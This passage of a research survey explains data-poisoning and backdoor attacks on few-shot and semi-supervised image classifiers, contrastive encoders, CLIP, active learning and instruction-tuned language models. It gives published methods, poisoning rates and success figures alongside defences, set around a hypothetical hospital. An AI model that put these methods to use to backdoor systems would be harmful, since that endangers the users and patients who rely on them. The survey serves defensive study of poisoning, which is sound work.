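Liu and colleagues designed their own attack to avoid both obstacles. They first use the victim's encoder to search for a small patch that shifts features as far as possible, which makes v large. The patch covers 16 × 16 pixels of an 84 × 84 image, about 4% of its area, and never appears in the support set. They then alter all 25 support images, changing each pixel by no more than about 3% of the brightness range. The altered images have correct labels and show no visible pattern. The changes move the features of the attacker's chosen class towards those of images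 with the patch, and move the features of the other classes away. A penalty keeps all the features fairly close to where they started.

In the simplified network, altering the other classes as well as A makes the attack much stronger. Moving only A's average by 0.2v gives the trigger an advantage of 0.36‖v‖², and also moving the other averages by −0.2v raises it to 0.80‖v‖². A clean scan ends up 0.04‖v‖² further from every average, so its diagnosis doesn't change. In the experiment on Baseline++, the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time when only the chosen class was altered, 73.8% when only the other classes were, and 89.1% when both were. The attack harmed clean accuracy more than it does in the simplified network, and clean accuracy was lowest when all the images were altered.

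The attack also had a 77.1% success rate with a single image per class, and its success levelled off beyond about 15 images per class. Against six other few-shot methods, the rate ranged from 60.4% to 87.3%. Patch size mattered more. On Baseline++, a 6 × 6 patch worked on 36.6% of test images and a 26 × 26 patch on 99.1%, so an attacker who has to keep the trigger small at diagnosis would succeed much less often.

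### How realistic the support-set attacks are

The attack by Liu and colleagues requires control of the whole support set, and it became less successful as fewer images were altered. If the hospital collected most of its 25 scans itself, nobody outside can alter them all without breaking into its systems. Full control is more plausible if all the scans come from one public collection of rare cases. Liu and colleagues also mention a benign use in which data owners, who do control every image, alter their own images and later check for the backdoor to find out who trained on them without permission.

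The attacker must also know the encoder. When Liu and colleagues designed the poison on one encoder and the victim used another, the success rate averaged about 20%, no higher than with an unpoisoned model. Designing the poison on several encoders at once raised it above 40%. Poison also transferred poorly between encoders for Oldewage and colleagues, whose attack had a different goal, and in the attacks on frozen encoders in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark.

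This barrier protects the hospital only if its choice of encoder is hard to guess. Projects that publish their methods often name the encoder, and if most projects in a field download the same two or three, an attacker can prepare for each. Training a private encoder would help, but few organisations that are short of labels can afford it. Continuing to train a public encoder on the hospital's own unlabelled scans might change its features enough to disrupt the poison, although none of these experiments tested that.

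The backdoor attacks require someone to add the patch to the scan at diagnosis, and feature collision requires the attacker to have a copy of the target patient's scan in advance. An insider could do either, but a stranger who uploads images to a website probably could not.

### A backdoor inside the encoder

In a feature collision attack, the attacker alters an image so that the encoder gives it features close to those of a target image. Someone who publishes the encoder can instead train it to produce the features they want for a chosen image, which doesn't require access to the support set.

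Yao and colleagues call their version of this a latent backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants any face with a certain patch to pass for a particular employee. The attacker takes a public face-recognition network and adjusts its early layers so that a face with the patch produces nearly the same features as the employee's face. The employee is not among the people the network can identify, so testing the published network for wrong answers does not reveal the backdoor. When a company later trains a new last layer on clean photographs of its staff, that layer learns to link those features to the employee's name, which completes the backdoor.

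The table gives the average success rates and the accuracy of the finished classifiers on clean images.

| New task | Attack success, several images of the target class | Attack success, one image | Accuracy with a clean encoder | Accuracy with a poisoned encoder (several images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
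| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

"Several" means 45 or 50 images for the first three tasks and three for irises. The iris task is the closest to few-shot learning because it uses 16 images of each of 520 people and only the last layer is trained. The 5.6-point drop on faces could reveal the attack, but only to someone who also has a clean encoder to compare.

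A latent backdoor depends on the victim leaving the altered layers frozen, and the attacker can recommend this in the instructions that come with the model. Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and only training several layers disrupted the attack, with some loss of accuracy. The hospital would have trouble using this defence with 25 scans, because freezing layers is its main protection against overfitting.

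*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) removed the need for labelled images from other classes of the victim's task. The attacker uses a collection of unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the class that the trigger should produce, for example a photo of a truck found online. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder so that images with the trigger get features similar to those of the truck photo. The truck photo itself must keep features close to those the clean encoder gives it. All other clean images must too, so that the encoder remains useful.

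Removing any one of these conditions weakened the attack. With all three, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of test images containing the trigger. Without the condition on the truck's own features, the success rate fell to 59.2%. Without the condition on other clean images, it fell to 9.1%, and clean accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 50.1%, because the classifier no longer recognised the truck.

Jia and colleagues pretrained an encoder on one set of photographs, added a backdoor, and used the encoder to build classifiers for three other tasks. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% to 99.7% of images with the trigger, compared with 2.8% to 37.5% when the encoder was clean. With a backdoored version of an encoder published by Google, the rates were 98.9% to 99.99%. Accuracy on images without the trigger changed by less than one percentage point in most cases and rose by about ten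 on house numbers, so good test results are no evidence that an encoder is safe.

### Whether few labels help against a poisoned encoder

The classifiers in *BadEncoder* learned from between 5,000 and 73,257 labelled images, so the attack's success rates do not directly apply to a hospital with 25 labelled images. However, the attack depends little on the labels. If the classifier gives the reference image the class that the attacker wants, it will usually give images with the trigger the same class.

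A few-shot classifier makes more mistakes, including on the attacker's reference image. Misclassifying that image can make the attack much less likely to succeed. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks as references. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the one photograph the classifier recognised, but 11.6% and 0.2% of the time with the two it misclassified. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.2%.

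In Liu and colleagues' tests, few-shot classifiers were right about 65% to 71% of the time without poison. If a classifier had an independent 70% chance of classifying each reference image correctly, it would get at least one of three right 97% of the time. Scarce labels would then do little to protect the hospital from an attacker who collects a few reference images, though even three may be hard to find for a rare lung condition.

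The attack works even when there are no labelled examples, and so no support set to inspect. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar features. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP picks the sentence whose features are most similar to the photograph's. Jia and colleagues altered only the image encoder. In three tasks with this kind of classifier, the backdoor worked on 99.8% to 100% of images with the trigger.

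### Adapting image-and-text models with a few examples

Developers can also adapt CLIP with a small labelled set, for example by using its image encoder like any other. Liu and colleagues tried their support-set attack on four versions of the encoder. The success rate ranged from 81.8% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 95.9%. Both were mostly higher than with the smaller encoder in their main experiments. The researchers suggest that CLIP separates the classes so cleanly that a trigger can move an image well outside all of them.

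A better encoder therefore made the few-shot classifier both more accurate and easier to backdoor. This is compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which predicts that better encoders let a learner tolerate more poison, because the attacker here altered all 25 images, more than any learner could tolerate. The result is little evidence of what an attacker could do with only one or two images.

Prompt learning is another way to adapt CLIP. The developer leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors, which replace words in the sentence for each class (*BadPromptFL*, 2025). Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each give 8,192 numbers to learn, and all the classes can share them.

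A prompt consists of few numbers, which leaves less room for a backdoor, but still enough for one. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes BadCLIP, an attack that Bai and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker trains the prompt vectors together with a trigger made of faint noise, and makes the prompt depend on the image, so that the trigger affects both the image features and the text features that CLIP compares. Because the attacker has to train the prompt, a hospital can avoid the attack by training its own prompt on its own scans instead of downloading a finished one.

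Poisoning is also a risk in federated learning, where several institutions train a model together by exchanging updates instead of data. This appeals to hospitals that are not allowed to share scans. *BadPromptFL* and *SABRE-FL* study backdoors in prompts trained this way. One dishonest participant can submit updates from poisoned examples that the others never see. The main safeguard of a small dataset is that someone can look at every image, and federated learning gives that up.

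Defenders can also train prompts to suppress a backdoor already present in a CLIP model, as in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) and *Neural Antidote* (2025). In the attacks these papers address, the attacker doesn't need access to the finished encoder, but instead adds a small number of images with the trigger to the pretraining data. Each image is paired with a caption for the attacker's chosen class, and CLIP learns to associate the trigger with that class.

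## Using unlabelled data to make up for missing labels

A hospital with 25 labelled scans may have access to tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, in its own archive or in public collections. Semi-supervised learning trains one model on both kinds. The labelled scans link a few images to named conditions, and the unlabelled scans give the model many more examples of how scans vary.

### How FixMatch spreads a few labels

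*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined two older ideas, pseudo-labelling and consistency, the principle that a distorted copy of an image should get the same label as the original. Later researchers often chose this method as a target for attacks.

FixMatch handles each unlabelled image in three steps.

1. It makes a mildly altered copy, perhaps flipped or shifted by up to 12.5%, and the model gives each class a probability.
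2. If the highest probability is at least 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image has no effect on this round of training.
3. It makes a heavily distorted copy, for instance with a square blanked out, and trains the model to give that copy the pseudo-label.

The loss for one batch of images is

L = L_labelled + λ (1/m) Σ [max q(u) ≥ 0.95] ℓ(f_θ(u′), ŷ(u))

L_labelled is the ordinary loss on the labelled images, and m is the number of unlabelled images in the batch. For each unlabelled image u, q(u) is the list of class probabilities from the mild copy, ŷ(u) is the most probable class, and u′ is the distorted copy. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set λ to 1 and used seven unlabelled images for every labelled one.

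Early in training, few images pass the 95% threshold, and those that do tend to resemble a labelled image. Training on them makes the model more confident about images that are slightly less similar, so the labels gradually spread to more of the unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached 88.6% accuracy with 40 labels (four per class) and 94.9% with 250. An older form of pseudo-labelling reached only about 50% with 250 labels.

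Nobody checks the pseudo-labels, so if the model confidently assigns a wrong one, later training reinforces the mistake and may lead the model to mislabel similar images.

### A chain of images between two classes

Carlini built a targeted attack on this spreading process in 2021. The attacker chooses a target image and a wrong class for it, then finds a labelled training image that belongs to that class. The attacker adds the target to the unlabelled pool, together with a series of blends that change gradually from the labelled image into the target.

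The model first learns the labelled image. It then becomes confident about the first blend, which looks almost the same, and gives it the same label. Training on that blend makes the model confident about the next one, and so on until the label reaches the target. In one run that Carlini recorded, the model gave the attacker's label to the start of the chain after about ten passes through the data, and to the target after 80.

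A one-dimensional example shows why the attacker needs a whole chain. Suppose each scan is described by a single measurement, and a learner copies a label to any unlabelled scan within 1 unit of a labelled one. A labelled scan of condition A lies at 0, the target lies at 10, and the nearest genuine scan of condition B lies at 12. Poisoned scans at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on let label A spread to the target. If the scans at 4.5 and 5 are missing, the gap is 1.5 units and the label stops at 4. Some of Carlini's attacks failed in the same way, when the label spread through most of the blends but did not reach the target.

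With FixMatch and 40 labels on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images (about 50) succeeded in seven of eight attempts. All eight attempts succeeded at both 0.2% and 0.5%. Across three semi-supervised methods and three datasets, the average success rate was 67% at 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. Carlini compares this with clean-label attacks on ordinary labelled training, which needed to poison 1% of the data to achieve the same goal.

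With only eight attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Carlini also chose the spacing of the blends by comparing eleven options on this same task, and the other ten succeeded between zero and five times out of eight at 0.1%. The reported rate is therefore probably a little high, although the chosen spacing also worked seven times out of eight on photographs of house numbers.

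A larger experiment with 1,600 models gives a steadier estimate, though Carlini halved the unlabelled pool and cut training to a quarter. In this experiment, 51% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was about 85% when the attacker wanted the label "bird" or "cat" and 25% for "horse". Some target images resisted nearly every attempt, and Carlini could not explain why.

### Whether more labels protect the model

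Carlini repeated the attack with 40, 250 and 4,000 labels while poisoning the same 0.1% of the unlabelled images. This is one of the experiments needed to separate the effect of scarce labels from that of the method that compensates for them. The table combines his CIFAR-10 results with the accuracies that Sohn and colleagues measured in separate runs without poisoning. MixMatch and UDA are two other semi-supervised methods.

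| Labels | MixMatch: accuracy | MixMatch: attacks that worked | UDA: accuracy | UDA: attacks that worked | FixMatch: accuracy | FixMatch: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52% | 5/8 | 71% | 5/8 | 89% | 7/8 |
| 250 | 89% | 4/8 | 91% | 5/8 | 95% | 7/8 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 1/8 | 95% | 2/8 | 96% | 7/8 |

Using a hundred times as many labels seems to have helped with MixMatch and UDA, but made no visible difference with FixMatch. A gap as wide as MixMatch's, 5/8 against 1/8, would appear in about one comparison in eight even if the labels made no difference, but the similar fall for UDA makes chance less likely. On the house numbers, no method showed a clear trend. With 40, 250 and 4,000 labels, MixMatch's results were 6/8, 4/8 and 5/8, UDA's were 5/8, 4/8 and 4/8, and FixMatch's were 7/8, 6/8 and 7/8.

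Carlini suggests that extra labels protect a model because it has to guess less. In the one-dimensional example, a labelled scan of condition B at 10.5 would give the target its correct label before the chain reached it. He doesn't explain why extra labels didn't help FixMatch.

The choice of method mattered more consistently. With 250 labels and 0.2% poison, the attack worked more than 80% of the time on FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, but rarely on four older methods that reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini trained the three newer methods for less time and with a smaller network, their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80% and the attack succeeded less often. He suspects that the better methods extract more information from unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones. He developed the attack on the newer methods and concedes that he may have unintentionally tuned it to them, though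 he thinks the attack is too simple for that.

Improving accuracy can therefore make a model easier or harder to poison, depending on how it is done. Spreading the existing labels further makes the attack easier, while adding more labels makes it harder for some methods. This is consistent with the link the Lethal Dose Conjecture draws between data efficiency and tolerance to poisoning, because FixMatch can learn from 40 labels only by also using a pool of unlabelled data that the attacker can reach.

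### What the attacker has to know

Like feature collision, the basic attack requires a copy of the target image in advance. It also requires at least one labelled training image.

An attacker who has no labelled image can start the chain from an unlabelled image of the desired class and hope that the model labels it correctly. In Carlini's tests, this produced the desired label in 17 of 48 attempts with 0.5% poison and in 24 of 48 with 1%, but every attempt made the model misclassify the target. That could be enough for an attacker who wants a patient to receive a wrong diagnosis and doesn't care which one.

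A pretrained model makes the attack easier if the attacker knows its weights. The attacker can look for an image that is very close to the target but that the model already misclassifies, so the wrong label has a much shorter distance to spread. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, this worked in eight of ten attempts.

Simple blends look like double exposures, so anyone reviewing the scans could remove them without medical training. Carlini therefore also used an image generator to make the intermediate images look more natural. This version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts, although with 1% of the data poisoned.

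### Watching the guesses change during training

Carlini's main defence is to look for images whose predictions follow one another during training. This pattern suggests poisoning because each poisoned image's pseudo-label depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain, while many images influence the pseudo-label of an ordinary unlabelled image.

After every pass through the data, the defender records how much the model's prediction for each unlabelled image has changed. For images u and v, the defender then compares the changes for u with the changes for v one pass later:

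D(u, v) = Σ_i ‖Δ_i(u) − Δ_{i+1}(v)‖²

Here Δ_i(u) is the change in the class probabilities for u after pass i. Suppose the probability of condition A rises by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in successive passes for one scan, and by the same amounts one pass later for another. D is then zero, which suggests that the first scan is influencing the second. The defender averages D over each image's five closest matches and removes images with a very low average.

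In a FixMatch run with 0.2% poison, the clean images scored 0.02 on average, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The method separated the two groups perfectly in every successful attack that Carlini tested. In failed attacks, the method still caught all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The defender then retrains without the flagged images, which doubles the training time.

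The clean images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another. A hospital's archive may contain many near-duplicates, such as repeat scans of one patient, and removing them could leave even fewer examples of a rare condition. Results on photographs of everyday objects can't show how often that would happen.

Carlini expected later attacks to defeat this defence. The test also favoured the defender, because the attacker made no attempt to hide the trace. Researchers soon published an attack that doesn't pass a label along a chain, and such an attack might not leave the same trace.

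### Backdoors through the unlabelled pool

In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) planted backdoors while assuming a much less informed attacker. This attacker knows the class names and the semi-supervised method, but has none of the victim's training data and doesn't know the network's design.

The poisoned images are ordinary pictures of the attacker's target class, overlaid with a faint grid that serves as the trigger. At first the model recognises the object and gives each picture its correct pseudo-label. It then trains on many pictures with the same label and the same grid, and the grid is easier to learn than the varied appearance of the object. After training, the grid alone is enough to make the model predict that label.

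Earlier backdoor attacks failed in this setting. One of them, Narcissus, worked on 99.5% of triggered images when the victim trained on a fully labelled set with heavy distortions, but on almost none in semi-supervised training. Poisoned images in a labelled set already carry the attacker's label, whereas in unlabelled data the model has to assign it, and Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the Narcissus trigger prevented this. Their own trigger, a grid, repeats across the whole picture, so it survives when the training method blanks out a square or adds noise.

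The table shows attack success rates as percentages. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training data, or 0.1% for UDA on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and STL-10 has ten classes of larger photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 51.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.1 | not tested |
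| FixMatch | 88.1 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | not tested |

The rate was above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, 0.2% is only 100 images.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the number of labels. The attack's success rate stayed above 70% in every case. As labels were added, it fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, but rose and then fell on the house numbers dataset. Against FixMatch, it was nearly always above 90%. This agrees with Carlini's result that extra labels did little to protect FixMatch, even though the two attacks had different goals and designs.

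The attack worked best at poisoning rates between 0.2% and 0.4%. At higher rates, the model gave some of the poisoned pictures other labels, so the grid no longer pointed to a single class. The attack also tended to do worse when the model recognised the chosen class poorly. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the model recognised two of the classes only 72% and 65% of the time, and backdoors for those classes were weaker. A rare lung condition that the model can barely recognise might be a difficult target for the same reason.

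*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reached similar conclusions with two other attacks. Both worked consistently when the trigger could survive the distortions and the changes to the image were moderate. The paper distinguishes poisoned images that create a weak backdoor from others that strengthen it, which suggests an attacker doesn't need every image to do both.

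Anti-backdoor learning, another defence that monitors training, failed against the grid. It looks for examples whose loss falls unusually fast, because a trigger is normally easier to learn than an object. But in semi-supervised training, heavy distortion kept the loss on poisoned pictures close to the loss on clean ones. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 88.1% without the defence and 89.3% with it. The best of the four other defences that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, which retrains the finished model, still left the rate at 64.0%. They did not test Carlini's comparison of how predictions change, so it is unclear whether that works against backdoors.

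### Pretraining an encoder without labels

The hospital can also train an encoder on its unlabelled scans before it uses any labels. Self-supervised learning does this with a task that needs no human answers. In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different images apart. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) explains that some methods don't explicitly push the features of different images apart, but all need some way to stop the encoder from giving every image the same features.

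The hospital then trains a small classifier on these features, using its 25 labelled scans. Earlier research on compromised encoders looked at attackers who publish a finished encoder, but here the attacker only needs to get images into the data the hospital uses to train its own encoder.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a small patch onto half the training images of one class, or about 650 images. They pretrained encoders on about 130,000 images from 100 classes, of which the poisoned images made up 0.5%. They then trained a linear classifier on clean labelled images, using first about 13 per class and then about 130.

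The table gives accuracy on clean images and the share of patched test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class. With unpoisoned encoders, that share was about 1% or less.

| Pretraining method | 13 labels per class: accuracy | 13 labels per class: attack success | 130 labels per class: accuracy | 130 labels per class: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 9% | 62% | 12% |
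| BYOL | 62% | 29% | 73% | 38% |
| MSF | 60% | 17% | 68% | 30% |
| Jigsaw | 20% | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| RotNet | 20% | 1% | 41% | 1% |

Using ten times as many clean labels made the attack more successful against all three vulnerable methods. This is probably because the poisoned encoder places patched images close to the attacker's class, and a better classifier more reliably assigns images in that region to that class.

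MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all train an encoder to give two copies of an image similar features. Saha and colleagues think this makes the encoder good at detecting the attacker's patch, because the patch looks nearly the same in both copies and is easy to match. The patch occurs only with one class, so the encoder associates it with that class. When they put the patch in only one of the two copies, the number of patched images assigned to the attacker's class fell from 461 to 52. Jigsaw, which rearranges pieces of an image, and RotNet, which predicts how far an image has been rotated, don't match copies. They resisted the attack but produced much poorer classifiers.

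The attack's success with MoCo v2 rose to about 34% when poisoned images made up 1% of the data, and nearly disappeared when they made up 0.05%, or about 65 images. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share was too low. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a larger dataset, even if they made up a small share of it.

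### Captions in place of labels

Contrastive learning on images and text, the method behind CLIP, offers some evidence for that suggestion. Training makes the similarity ⟨f(a), g(b)⟩ between image features f(a) and text features g(b) high for an image and its own caption, and low for an image and other captions. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, each image has one matching caption and 1,023 others. Developers collect the pairs online, so nobody has to label the images.

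In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed that an attacker can also poison a model through captions. For a targeted attack, they paired the target image with several different captions describing another object. Training can match an image to a caption by changing the features of either one, but the attack works only if the image's features change. Varied captions make this easier, because changing the features of one image takes less adjustment than changing those of many captions.

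Three poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.0001%) gave the target the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of attempts. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts with 15 poisoned pairs. The attacker in these tests controlled the exact target image, as in Carlini's chain.

A backdoor needed more poisoned images. When 300 of the 3 million images (0.01%) carried the trigger patch, the attack succeeded about half the time if the user classified images by comparing them with written descriptions. Carlini and Terzis also trained a linear classifier on the image features, using 50,000 labelled photographs. The backdoor sometimes failed against this classifier even when it worked with written descriptions, and they could not explain why. They did not test a classifier trained on only a few labelled examples.

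They then kept 300 poisoned images and reduced the dataset from 3 million pairs to 50,000, which raised the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 0.6%. The backdoor's strength hardly changed. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at 2 million and 3 million. To save computation, they measured strength by how similar the features of two patched images became rather than by how often the attack succeeded. Even so, the results resemble what Souly and colleagues later found in language models, in 2025, which is that once there were enough poisoned examples, their number mattered more than their share of the data.

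Larger networks were also easier to attack here. The backdoor always failed in a network with 1 million weights, worked in some runs with 5 million, and worked reliably with 30 million.

### Defences for contrastive pretraining

Saha and colleagues removed most of the backdoor by training a new encoder, using only clean images, to copy the relationships between images in the poisoned encoder's features. Clean images don't contain the patch, so the new encoder isn't trained to copy the poisoned encoder's response to it. This reduced the number of patched images assigned to the attacker's class from 1,683 to 38.

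The defence doesn't need labels, but it needs plenty of images known to be clean. When the clean images amounted to a quarter of the original dataset, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a tenth it fell to 38.3%, and with a twentieth to 32.1%. A hospital that scraped scans from the internet because it had too few of its own would have few it knew to be clean, so it would lose more accuracy.

In 2022, *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* noted that existing attacks on self-supervised learning were mostly weaker than those on labelled training, and asked whether self-supervised learning was naturally resistant. Later work gives little support for relying on such resistance. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that the loss on poisoned images tends to fall about as fast as the loss on clean ones, and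 that their features mix with those of the attacker's target class. This undermines defences that look for examples the model learns too quickly or rely on poison forming a separate cluster.

The early experiments used a visible patch. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that invisible triggers designed for labelled training worked less well on self-supervised learning, because they resembled the distortions that the encoder learns to ignore. They designed an invisible trigger that differs from those distortions, and report that it strongly resists existing defences. In January 2026, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* still called for new defences that account for how the encoder arranges its features.

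### Getting chosen for labelling

In active learning, the radiologist labels the scans that the model ranks highest. A common method ranks scans by margin, the difference between the model's highest and second-highest class probabilities, with the smallest margin first. If a scan gets 48% for condition A and 45% for condition B, its margin is 3 percentage points and the radiologist's label should be informative. A scan with 95% for A and 2% for B has a margin of 93 points and stays in the unlabelled pool.

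An attacker who wants a backdoor in a system that chooses which images to have labelled needs an image that confuses the model but not the annotator. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) created faint triggers that lowered the model's margin on pictures of the attacker's chosen class. The system therefore picks these pictures for labelling, the annotator labels them correctly, and the next round of training links the trigger to that class.

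The attack worked on more than 90% of test images containing the trigger, without lowering accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the poisoned images that the model trained on came to less than 0.1% of the real training set. The attacker didn't know the model's weights but could send it images and see its outputs, access that a private hospital system might not allow.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried the attack on their own model through Amazon's SageMaker, a commercial service that pays people to label data. In a set of 1,000 clean and triggered images, every triggered image passed the default selection test. Annotators gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted and 99.1% of the clean images the correct label.

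*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* later attacked three selection rules by optimising poisoned images so that the model would be uncertain about them. Across tests on three datasets with two kinds of trigger, the highest attack success rate was 94%, with poison budgets of 0.5% to 1.0%.

Selection can greatly increase the share of poison in a small labelled set. Suppose the hospital has 50,000 unlabelled scans, 25 of them poisoned, and its radiologist labels 50 per round, as the ophthalmologists in Seoul did. Choosing scans at random would include a poisoned one about once in 40 rounds. If all 25 rank in the top 50, the radiologist labels them in the first round. The training set then contains 25 original scans, 25 new clean ones and 25 poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate rises from 0.05% in the pool to 33% in the training set. This is the worst case for the hospital. The published experiments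 started from much larger labelled sets, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work after such a round.

Poison has to make the model unsure to work against active learning, but confident to work against pseudo-labelling. Some systems combine the two methods and are open to both kinds of poison. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) describes an earlier method that sends an image to an annotator when the model's confidence is low and otherwise uses the model's own label. An attacker who can't get an image past the annotator could then try to make the model confident enough to skip the annotator.

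Discarding unusual scans before the radiologist sees them would remove some of this poison. But Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that active learning needs unusual examples, because the model can learn the most from them.

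## Teaching language models with few examples

The imaginary hospital now wants a language model to turn radiology reports into letters that patients can understand, but it has few examples of such letters. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) names three ways to adapt a general-purpose model to a new task.

- Fine-tune it on instructions. Radiologists write sample letters, and training shifts the model's weights until it produces similar ones. Experiments from 2026 used between 200 and about 36,400 examples. They can come from staff, a vendor or a public repository such as Hugging Face.
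- Train it on preferences. The model drafts two letters for the same report and someone picks the better one, so the model learns which kind of answer people favour. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 used between 2,000 and about 42,500 judgements. Paid annotators, ordinary users or another language model can supply them.
- Put examples in the prompt. The hospital pastes two or three finished letters above each new report, and no weights change. Anyone who can edit the prompt, or a file that the software copies into it, can supply an example.

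Developers often combine these methods. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labellers, then trained it further on rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of the prompts came from customers, so outsiders were already contributing to the training data.

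The attacks on these methods described below are laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers poisoned data and then trained on it themselves.

### Poisoned instructions

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested whether poisoned examples can affect tasks that the attacker never touched. The researchers fine-tuned models on ten sentiment and toxicity classification datasets of about 500 examples each. They spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, across five of the datasets. Each poisoned example mentioned a chosen name and had the favourable label.

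They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other datasets. When the poisoned examples had wrong labels, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified 92.8% of these texts as favourable. When the labels were correct, it misclassified 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with 400 poisoned examples. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

A simple classifier that counts words shows why some correctly labelled examples teach the association faster than others. If the name appears c times in a favourable text, and the classifier currently gives that text a probability p of being favourable, one training step raises the weight on the name in proportion to

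c(1 − p)

A text that mentions the name once and scores 92% contributes 0.08, while one that mentions it three times and scores only 22% contributes 2.34, about 29 times as much. But choosing poison by a similar rule did not always help. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, random choice did better on new datasets about positive and negative opinions (83.8% against 69.2%) and worse on those about toxicity (37.7% against 70.7%).

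Wan and colleagues also tried to ruin the model's answers on any task that mentioned the name. They used 756 poisoned examples each time and varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. When all the poisoned examples were in two tasks, inserting the name lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. When the examples were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. The largest model, with 11 billion weights, lost less than the smallest in this attack, although larger models had been easier to poison in the first attack.

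### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

An attacker can fit far fewer poisoned examples into a small instruction set. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights on the mixture. The poisoned examples taught a model to include a chosen kind of content, such as a place name or a year, in its answers on one task. The task itself acted as the trigger, so the attack needed no special phrase.

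On a task that asked for poems, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average, across all the models and 16 versions of the poison. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the version that worked best on each. The averages on two story-writing tasks were 22.0% and 12.3%. On unrelated tasks the content appeared in about 0.5% of answers, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point, so neither check would have revealed the attack.

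The 1% poisoning rate understates how much of the relevant data the attacker controlled. The 1,000 clean examples came from 20 other tasks and included no poems, so the attacker supplied every example of the task under attack. The hospital would be in the same position if it added ten letters from a stranger to a dataset that contained no other letters. The experiment does not show how well ten poisoned letters would work alongside 50 clean ones.

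When a poisoned answer mentioned a fixed word or name five times instead of once, the average success rate of poisoning rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. Longer answers were harder to poison, and with a single mention the success rate fell from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 11.4% for answers of 1,000. Model size made almost no difference to the success rate.

The training method seemed to matter most. When Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, attack success averaged 43.1%, compared with only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that the learning rate strongly affects how much poison an attack needs, so the comparison cannot show that LoRA itself caused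 the difference. The question matters to anyone with few examples because LoRA is a cheap and common way to fine-tune a large model.

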